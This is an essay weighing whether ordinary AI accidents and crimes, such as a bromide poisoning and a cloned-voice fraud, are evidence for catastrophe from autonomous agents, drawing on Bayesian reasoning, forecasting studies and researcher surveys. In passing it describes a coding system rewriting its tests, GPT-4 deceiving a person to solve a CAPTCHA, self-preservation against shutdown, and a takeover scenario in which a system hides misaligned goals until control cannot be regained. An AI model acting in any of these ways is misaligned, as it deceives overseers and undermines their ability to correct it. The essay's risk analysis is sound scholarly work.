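# AI Accidents and Crime as Evidence about Catastrophe from Autonomous Agents

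## Ordinary AI harms and global catastrophe: the distinction

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already injure people by accident, and criminals already use them to steal. Some researchers also fear that future systems that can act on their own for long periods could cause a catastrophe for humanity. People often discuss the two concerns together, as if today's harms were early signs of the larger danger. Whether they are early signs depends on how the two kinds of harm differ.

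Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. He had bromide poisoning and recovered after three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody can be certain what answer he received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide but no specific health warning. In response to questions for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms,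 under which its services are not for diagnosis or treatment.

The second case is a fraud. In early 2025, callers used AI to imitate the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked prominent business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost one million euros. He believed the Bank of Italy would repay him, according to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*. Police then found the money in a foreign account and froze it, as Reuters reported in *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025).

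*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström 2024) outlines a catastrophe that differs from these ordinary harms. In this scenario, developers build a system that far exceeds people in the skills needed to take control of the world, and its goals do not match human welfare. The system hides the mismatch while people can still switch it off. It needs no robots, because it can persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Once it is strong enough, it stops hiding, and by then people can no longer take back control. Doctors cured the man who ate bromide and the police froze Moratti's money, but nobody would be able to make such repairs after a takeover.

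### Terms

An *AI accident* is harm that results from an AI system's failure or use and that neither the developer nor the user intended. The bromide poisoning is an example. Someone may still be to blame for an accident, so unintended harm counts even if a company ignored a known fault. An *AI-enabled crime* is an offence that a person commits using an AI system as a tool, as Moratti's callers did. *Ordinary harms* are AI accidents and AI-enabled crimes on the scale seen so far. *Misuse* is broader than crime because it covers any deliberate use of AI to do harm, including a government's use of AI to hunt down dissidents when its own laws allow it.

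*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not want. It can be trivial. For example, a coding system that is rewarded when a program passes certain tests may rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*. An *autonomous agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A system that responds to "arrange my trip" by comparing flights, paying for one and writing to the hotel is an autonomous agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question about salt.

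*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Häggström's example is self-preservation. A system can't promote its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off, whether its goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips. People disagree about how far real systems would act on such reasons.

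A *global catastrophe* is an event that does serious damage worldwide. In numerical comparisons, the term means the death of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years, unless a study sets another threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic reached most of the world but falls below the 10% threshold, since it killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow could be existential even if it killed far fewer people.

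### The claim and the three inferences behind it

The claim examined here is that ordinary harms may raise interest in AI without being evidence that powerful agents will cause a catastrophe. For example, someone can accept that the bromide case led people to read about AI risk but deny that it gave them any reason to think a takeover more likely. The claim leaves open how likely a takeover is, so people who expect one for other reasons and people who think the idea absurd can both agree with it.

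If the claim is right, three common inferences are weaker than they look.

One argument holds that catastrophe must be a serious prospect because most AI researchers, who know the subject better than other people, worry about what AI may do. But a worried researcher may be worried about fraud. The scientist and author Gary Marcus had just signed an open letter of concern about AI, also signed by Elon Musk, when he published *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023. Yet he held that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had little to do with superintelligence, and his immediate fears were about unreliable software and criminals. He would rightly be counted among alarmed experts, but not among those who expected machines to escape control soon.

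A growing number of small accidents and crimes suggests that an enormous one will eventually happen if small and large events come from the same process, as they do with earthquakes. This reasoning applies much less well to cloned-voice fraud. A caller can steal only as much as the victim is able to transfer, and even a thousand such calls would not cause a loss of human control.

The inference from shared causes is that a flaw behind some small harm will persist in more powerful systems and do more damage there. A single well-understood incident could be enough to support it, provided that investigators have found the real cause and have grounds to think it will persist. The bromide case offers little such evidence, given what the doctors could establish. The system probably failed by giving an answer without a warning, which a man then followed for his own reasons, and nothing in the case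 suggests that the system had an aim.

### Where writers have drawn the line

Marcus separated "AGI (artificial general intelligence) risk", the risk of superintelligent machines beyond human control, from what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and has access to much of the world. In his view the critical variable is power, often in the form of access, and a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He thought even mediocre AI could contribute to a catastrophe, since terrorists with language models might help to bring about a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He worried about both risks, and called current models a dress rehearsal for later technology that may be harder to control.

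Häggström describes a similar split between two research communities. AI ethics deals mainly with harms from present technology, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy, while AI safety deals mainly with systems that could rival humanity for control. He calls this a difference of emphasis, with grey areas between the two. He also advises against the common labels "near-term" and "long-term". As late as 2021, forecasts tended to put the decisive breakthrough decades away, but by 2024 many put it less than ten years away. If those forecasts are right, both kinds of harm are near-term.

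Marcus and Häggström drew different lessons from an episode in which OpenAI observed GPT-4 trick a person into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Marcus took it as a sign of the mayhem that the model could cause in the hands of a bad actor. Häggström saw it as an early and fairly harmless sign of the skill at manipulation that a misaligned system would need. Both readings are reasonable, and we can't tell from this episode alone how much weight either deserves.

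Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish global catastrophes from other AI harms by size. They count only events that end in human extinction or the end of civilization, and they expressly exclude accidents with self-driving cars. Some of their scenarios describe a takeover in stages, in which an AI turns against its makers, escapes their control, hides on the internet and eventually gains power over the Earth. Others involve no such agent. For example, a computer virus with narrow AI, meaning AI that is good at only one kind of task, could be catastrophic if it reached the control systems of nuclear weapons. They still use the crash of an Uber test car to illustrate how errors by programmers, operators, managers and regulators together lead to disasters.

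Size and intention can vary separately, as a few of these cases show when set side by side.

| | Scale so far | Global scale |
|---|---|---|
| A person intends the harm | The cloned-voice fraud against Moratti | Terrorists use AI to help spread a pathogen (Marcus) |
| Nobody intends the harm, and the system has no unwanted aim | The bromide poisoning | An accident in critical infrastructure (Turchin and Denkenberger) |
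| Nobody intends the harm, and the system pursues an unwanted aim | A coding system rewrites its tests | An agent takes power that people cannot take back (Häggström) |

Fraud committed with a cloned voice is weaker evidence about a takeover by an AI agent than about an AI-assisted terrorist attack. The attack would be larger in scale, but a human would still be the culprit. A takeover would differ from the fraud in both scale and mechanism, with the agent rather than a human as the culprit. A coding system that cheats on its tests causes almost no harm, but it has more in common with a takeover than a million-euro fraud does, because the system itself misbehaves.

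### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

Some researchers think it is a mistake to sort catastrophes by intention. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), David Krueger (2023) argues that calling a disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wanted the result, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects something between the two, in which somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thinks most existential risk from AI is "structural" in this way, like climate change. A reader of the post traced the term to a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, which asked how a technology changes the situation in which people act, for instance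 by making competition look more winner-take-all.

The argument that followed was partly about English usage. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers merely need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

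The more important disagreement was about the concept. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended a distinction between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. He argued that newcomers need it because, when they hear that AI might kill everyone, they assume that somebody must have wanted it to. But he agreed that some cases are neither accidents nor misuse, such as two countries each using an AI to win a war and the fighting killing all of humanity. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that result, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes answered that he had called the division "pretty solid", not "rock solid", and that he regarded the unclear cases as exceptions.

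The distinction between accidents and crimes is solid enough for sorting ordinary harms. Moratti's callers meant to rob him, whereas nobody meant to poison the man with bromide. Krueger's objection is stronger when the question is what causes the harms. If competition leads companies to release systems before they are safe, a small accident and a catastrophe could share that cause even if the technical failures have nothing in common. A finding that a developer had skipped tests to beat a rival would therefore be evidence about the risk of catastrophe in a way that the injury itself is not.

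### One field or two

Another challenge concerns the line between catastrophic harms and other harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a takeover. They reject the "Catastrophic Conception", which reserves the field exclusively or primarily for research on catastrophic risks from future systems. To choose between concepts of AI safety, they ask which would best explain what unites the research and help reduce harm.

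On the first purpose, they point to common causes. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text on which developers trained them. They add that many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of known ones. AI that permanently disempowers people by undermining democracy, for example, would be a larger form of a harm that researchers on social harms already study. On the second purpose, they note that technical work is easier to do and to judge on systems that exist, and that a field reserved for future catastrophes would shut out people who know about present harms. They expect the objection that work on catastrophe would lose out in a broader field. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it earns on its merits, though they suspect that this would not put it ahead of other work.

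This is a strong case for putting the two groups of researchers in the same conferences, but a weaker one for treating one kind of harm as evidence of the other. Medicine includes both frostbite and cancer, but doctors don't estimate the risk of cancer from the number of frostbite cases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that applying lessons from present systems to future ones requires assuming that the two are sufficiently alike, and that this assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others. They also write that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

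The same caution applies to official categories. The International AI Safety Report 2026 classes both misleading medical advice and loss of control over AI systems as "malfunctions", according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Putting the bromide case and the takeover scenario in the same category does not by itself make one a forecast of the other. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a more substantial link, which is that agents may make ordinary unreliability worse because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

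How broadly people define "safety" depends partly on what they want the word for. Krueger recalls in a later post, *Alignment and safety, part one*, that around 2015 the term grew to include keeping self-driving cars from crashing, in what he sees as an effort to make the study of existential risk respectable. Others later popularised "existential safety" to counter this broadening. *Whose Safety?* (2026) deliberately adopts a narrow definition because that definition determines which risks trigger action inside AI companies. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, find both benefits and drawbacks in extending "safety" to milder harms, and decline to say whether the change is progress. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers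 mostly stay within their own fields and that the links between the fields are fragile.

The distinction can be useful without being sharp. One reader of Krueger's post compared it to gun violence. An actor may fire a real gun that he takes for a prop, a pupil may shoot classmates, and armies shoot at each other. All of these have tangled causes, but better safety protocols help with the first, legislation with the second and diplomacy with the third. Krueger rightly objected that AI is very unlike guns, but the point about remedies does not depend on the likeness. A bank can freeze a stolen million, for example, but it cannot reverse an AI takeover. People who ignore the distinction and call every failure a loss of control will raise false alarms, and may then miss a real early sign. Some cases will be borderline under any definitions. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus in the controls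 of nuclear weapons, which would be catastrophic in scale but would work much more like the malware that criminals already write than like a power-seeking agent.

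## When a harm counts as evidence for a larger risk

An event is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The amount of damage does not matter in itself. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of these two probabilities to calculate how much the event should change the probability of the hypothesis.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A person who puts the chance of something at 5% sees 5 chances for it and 95 against, so the odds are 1 to 19. After a new observation, the person multiplies those odds by a single number:

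*odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In this example with made-up numbers, Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that autonomous agents will cause a global catastrophe this century. She then learns that AI-enabled fraud has risen sharply. She thinks such a rise was 95% likely if agents are going to cause a catastrophe, because AI would have to improve quickly and thieves would benefit too. She thinks it was 90% likely even if they are not, because thieves take up any cheap tool that works. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so her odds of catastrophe rise from 1:19 to about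 1.06:19, and her estimate rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

Suppose she had instead learned of an incident in which nobody lost money but an agent knowingly broke an instruction, for instance by noting that a folder was off limits and then opening it. She thinks such an incident is 90% likely if agents will cause a catastrophe but only 45% likely if they will not. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so the new odds are 2 to 19 and her estimate nearly doubles, to about 9.5%.

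How strongly an event supports the fear also depends on how probable the event would be if the fear were mistaken. Both of these events fit the fear, the fraud slightly better, but they differ in that probability, and people who disagree about a real incident often disagree about it. A sceptic may think that agents break instructions for dull reasons, such as a muddled prompt, and that a breach was 85% likely even in a world that is not heading for catastrophe. If it was 90% likely in a world that is, the breach is no stronger evidence than the fraud. An investigation that ruled out the muddled prompt would restore much of the difference between the two events, so the cause of an incident can matter more than the damage it did.

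Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have a more general reservation about single probabilities. They argue that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. They imagine a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. We could reasonably put the chance of a star at one-sixth, counting only the certain side, or at four-sixths, counting every side that might have one. A single figure such as Anna's 5% leaves out that range. This is a bigger problem for her starting estimate than for the likelihood ratio. If Anna could say only that the risk was between 1% and 20%, a ratio of 2 would still raise the range to between 2% and 33%. But if she had no idea how common breaches would be in a safe world, she could not use the rule.

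### Why a hundred frauds are not a hundred updates

If Anna read a hundred fraud reports and treated each as an independent observation with the same ratio of 95 to 90, her estimate would climb from 5% to about 92%. That would be a mistake, because a hundred thieves using the same software tell her very little about autonomous agents.

She shouldn't multiply the ratios as if the reports were independent. For the second report, she needs its probability *given the first* under each hypothesis. Once she knows that voice cloning works and that criminals use it, she should expect more such frauds whether or not agents will ever cause a catastrophe. If the second report is 99% likely either way, its ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change her estimate of the risk.

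Breaches of instructions can also be redundant as evidence. A hundred breaches caused by one fault in one model provide little more evidence than a single breach. A breach by another company's model, or by the same model after its developers thought they had fixed the fault, provides at least some new evidence.

Further frauds can still be evidence about how well institutions respond to harm. If banks and police failed year after year to contain a fraud they understood well, Anna might conclude that institutions would also respond badly to a more dangerous technology. This is a reasonable argument for connecting ordinary harms to catastrophe, but the evidence is the failure to respond, and she should count that failure only once. A fraud that an agent had started by itself, to get money for its own purposes, would be a different kind of evidence, because a human thief would not explain it.

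### Signs that fail to appear

If a sign would raise an estimate, its absence has to lower it. Otherwise Anna could be sure in advance that her estimate would rise, and she ought to have raised it already. The same made-up numbers give both results:

| Observation | Likely if agents will cause a catastrophe | Likely if they will not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
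| AI-enabled fraud rises sharply | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| An agent knowingly breaks an instruction | 90% | 45% | 9.5% | 0.9% |

Before Anna knows whether there was a breach, she thinks the chance of one is about 47%. Her estimate would be 9.5% with a breach and 0.9% without one, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the 5% she started from. She was so sure fraud would rise that a rise barely changes her estimate. If fraud had not risen, she would have halved it, because that would suggest that AI was much less useful than she had thought.

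The absence of a warning sign is evidence against a larger risk only if people would have noticed the sign. Ten years without a known breach would be reassuring if independent testers had spent those years looking for one, but much less so if companies kept their records private or agents had become able to tell when they were being tested.

### A study of what would change people's minds

Few people have written down numbers like Anna's for real questions. The best attempt comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a study in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024, and the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

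It grew out of an earlier tournament with disappointing results, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) discussed threats to humanity for four months. The organisers rewarded them for sharing good arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worry.

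The new study therefore gave fewer people more time. It had 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 concerned participants (AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with an opponent in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other side's case well, so simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation for what followed.

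The median sceptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the response of governments and the public to AI risk as the reason.

The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept humanity below one million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The two groups still disagreed when asked about a less extreme outcome. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

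### Value of information

The likelihood ratio describes how much an event would mean if it happened. It doesn't show whether the event is worth waiting for, since the most alarming imaginable event may also be wildly improbable. For this the researchers used the *value of information*, which is how far the answer to a question is expected to move a person's estimate of a risk:

*value of information = (chance of yes × shift if yes) + (chance of no × shift if no)*

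They measured each shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They then expressed the total as a percentage of the score for a question whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. A question scores 0% if its answer would not change the estimated probability of the catastrophe.

One of the study's examples is a person who puts existential catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that AI will have this ability by then would raise the person's estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower the estimate to 15.7%. This question scores about 2%, which was high for the study. By the same formula, Anna's question about fraud scores 0.4% and her question about a breach scores about 11%. Her figures for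 the breach were generous. For the median participant in either group, no real question about events before 2030 scored close to 11%.

### Ordinary harms and dangerous capabilities compared

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions. The organisers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for more careful forecasts of about an hour. The scores below are medians from Rosenberg and colleagues, given as percentages of the perfect score. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

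| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks, and a cyber breach kills or injures at least 100 people | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| An AI system causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.41% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 1.35% | 0.90% |
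| METR finds the same capabilities (ten-minute forecast) | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| A large model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Researchers publish four examples of instrumental convergence in AI models | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Of the harms the study asked about, cyberattacks were the closest to an ordinary one. The concerned group put the chance of the attacks at 20% and the sceptics put it at 10%, so neither group thought them too far-fetched to consider. Yet the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 21% whether or not the attacks happened. At least half of the sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates either.

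People often discuss economic growth as an effect of AI, though it is hardly a harm. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the risk, and some pointed out that the American economy had previously grown by 4% a year. One participant thought that AI-driven growth could be a good sign, because AI would have to be fairly well behaved to be so useful, or a bad one, because it would have to be very capable. An event that is evidence both for and against the risk has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it is important for other reasons.

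The finding about replication and shutdown would be much stronger evidence, especially for the sceptics. If it occurred, their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about what AI might do, but many said a demonstration would impress them.

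These results are consistent with the view that a harm matters less as evidence than the mechanism behind it, but they are not strong proof. The cyberattack question had two conditions, and a breach that involved no AI could meet the second, so a yes would have been hard to interpret. The researchers also did not ask about cloned voices, bad medical advice or any of the small accidents that make up most ordinary harm. Finally, the METR question scored high among the sceptics only when they spent an hour on it. When they had ten minutes, it scored 0.05%, and nobody spent an hour on the cyberattack question.

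Four published demonstrations of instrumental convergence, an idea central to many arguments about dangerous agents, would not have changed the median person's view in either group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations "not very difficult" to produce. Another said that everything depended on who judged what counted as a demonstration. A question about agents can therefore be as uninformative as a question about fraud if the bar is so low that people expect the answer to be yes in any case.

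### When a harm is large enough to matter

An event that would change people's estimates a lot can still have a low value of information if they think it is unlikely. One example is the sceptics' response to "escalating warning shots", defined as two disasters caused by AI within three years of each other, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times as bad on either measure. The median sceptic said that such a sequence would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, more than the METR finding would. The sequence scored only 0.01% on value of information because the same group put its chance at 0.25%.

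The question's rules did not require an AI agent to cause the disaster. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon would count if the attacker could not have built so dangerous a weapon without advanced AI. This supports the view that ordinary harms and catastrophe are one continuous problem, because if misuse became deadly enough, even sceptics would take it as evidence of existential danger, even if a human intended it. But the step from Moratti's million euros to 10,000 deaths is enormous, and the sceptics were reacting to the deaths.

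The concerned group's answers were much less consistent. In ten-minute forecasts, its median estimate after such disasters was 37%. When participants had about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if no disaster had happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Such a disaster could show that AI is dangerous, or it could frighten governments into acting in time, and participants evidently disagreed about which effect would be larger.

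### How little one answer would settle

The researchers also asked which questions, once answered, would bring the two groups closer together. Answering the METR question would help most, but it would close only about 5% of the gap.

The researchers illustrate this with two participants under pseudonyms: Blake, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the capabilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so their disagreement would grow. If it did not, Blake would stay at just under 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, so their disagreement would shrink. Both thought the second outcome more likely, and after weighting the two outcomes, the researchers expected the gap of 22.7 percentage points to shrink by about 1.2 points.

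A few concerned participants thought a yes answer would be good news, because it would show that testers were catching dangerous abilities before anyone got hurt. One sceptic thought the abilities might exist "only barely" and might not lead to any harm.

Bayes' rule helps explain why 5% is not such a weak result. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a person needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208, which is nearly eight independent observations as strong as Anna's breach of an instruction. There is also a limit on how much sceptics can expect to learn, because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. But anyone who mistakenly counted a hundred frauds as a hundred separate updates would move all the way from sceptic to concerned on fraud alone.

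For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics found it more informative to ask whether superforecasters would come to see a risk of at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind as a sign that some unknown but convincing evidence had turned up, rather than simply following the crowd.

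The groups also disagreed about what good evidence looks like. The concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes. In a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned side has to rely on such arguments, since it must explain why the future will differ from a past in which no machine has ever threatened humanity. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a bad sign. This is a reasonable objection, but it is a stronger reason to doubt a high estimate than to accept one as low as 0.12%. The sceptics' own forecasting record came mostly from questions that were settled within two years.

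### Limits of the study, and events since 2023

Each side had only eleven people, and the organisers had picked them because they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues drew repeated random samples from each group to see how far the rankings depended on chance, and found that much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. The sceptics' question about superforecasters beat each of the others in only about three-quarters of the samples. The study can support a broad contrast between questions that scored near 1% and questions that scored zero, but it gives little basis for deciding which questions came second and third.

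Nobody knows whether people are good at predicting their own changes of mind. The researchers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. Concerned participants had often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to pay attention. Participants also answered one question at a time, so no one estimated the combined effect of a finding by METR and a case of AI writing better AI without permission, though the two would probably go together.

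The forecasts also date from when GPT-4 was new, and one of the questions already appears to have an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The sceptics had given a yes a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. Yet the question had scored just 0.29% with the concerned group and zero with the sceptics, so a surprising achievement can be weak evidence about catastrophe, for the same reason a shocking fraud can. The median concerned participant would even have been slightly less worried after a yes than after a no.

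The concerned group's leading question, whether at least three of five named researchers will halve their estimates by 2030, remains open. If fewer than three do, the group's median would rise to about 32%. One of the five, Paul Christiano, does not sound reassured. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. The sceptics' leading question depends on a survey of superforecasters in 2030.

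The METR question is harder to judge. Agents have worked around restrictions in real use since 2023, but the answer is yes only if a testing group finds all three capabilities, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. The wording is also disputable. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that, on one reading, a model built for specialised hardware would have to do something that would take a team of human engineers.

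In October 2026, METR leaned towards "not yet". In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low that July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But METR was not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk. This makes its view less reassuring, because the concerned participants had assumed that a no in 2030 would mean testers had looked properly and found nothing. Even on that assumption, their median estimate would fall only from 25% to about 23%.

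## What AI researchers' worries show

People who fear a catastrophe from AI often point out that the researchers who build it are worried too. The adversarial collaboration had only 22 participants, but thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about their fears. Their answers seem to conflict. In one survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

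### The worry researchers name first

The low figure comes from O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The results came out in March 2026, when the answers were 20 months old.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories and placed some answers in two or three.

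| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Errors and other limits on performance | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

No single worry dominates the researchers' answers. About 33 people named fraud, fewer than a third as many as named existential risk. The "malicious use" category is much larger, but it doesn't separate theft from terrorism with an engineered virus. One person in that category said they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence but feared "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations." Other answers were too short to show how much harm the writer had in mind.

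The 3.4% leaves out some people with related fears. Besides "alignment and control", there were categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%. Some answers may have been counted twice, so at most 12% of people, still a small minority, named anything close to the catastrophe scenario.

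O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it. Other answers support this conclusion. For example, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. When given a list of possible harms, researchers most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public had chosen in an earlier survey. But 51% of the researchers also agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, which seems inconsistent with seeing AI as an entirely normal technology. The team did not define AGI, so people may have agreed to different things. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment than those who did not, but few in either group did (5% and 1%).

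### The chance researchers give to extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey that asked for probabilities from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each person also answered a randomly chosen one of three questions about extinction.

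| Outcome | Answers | Median estimate | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI has extremely bad effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI causes the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |

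The question about control comes closest to the scenario in which an autonomous agent takes power. About half of the researchers who answered it gave the outcome it described at least a 10% chance. This is the strongest evidence in these surveys that AI researchers take the scenario seriously. Worry about fraud cannot explain their answers, because the question specified both the cause and the scale.

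However, the same researchers had doubts about one of the steps that would lead there. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But 54% thought that a well-known description of the alignment problem, in which an advanced system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

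It is also unclear how many researchers had extinction in mind. Three of the four questions included permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, and the other gave extinction only as an example. Katja Grace leads the surveys for the research group AI Impacts. In its *FAQ*, where she answered critics in October 2025, she accepts that researchers may assign only a small share of the risk to literal extinction, since some of them wrote in other disasters. The distinction matters little for this comparison, because a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived, but it would matter a good deal to someone using the figures to predict deaths.

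### How both findings can hold

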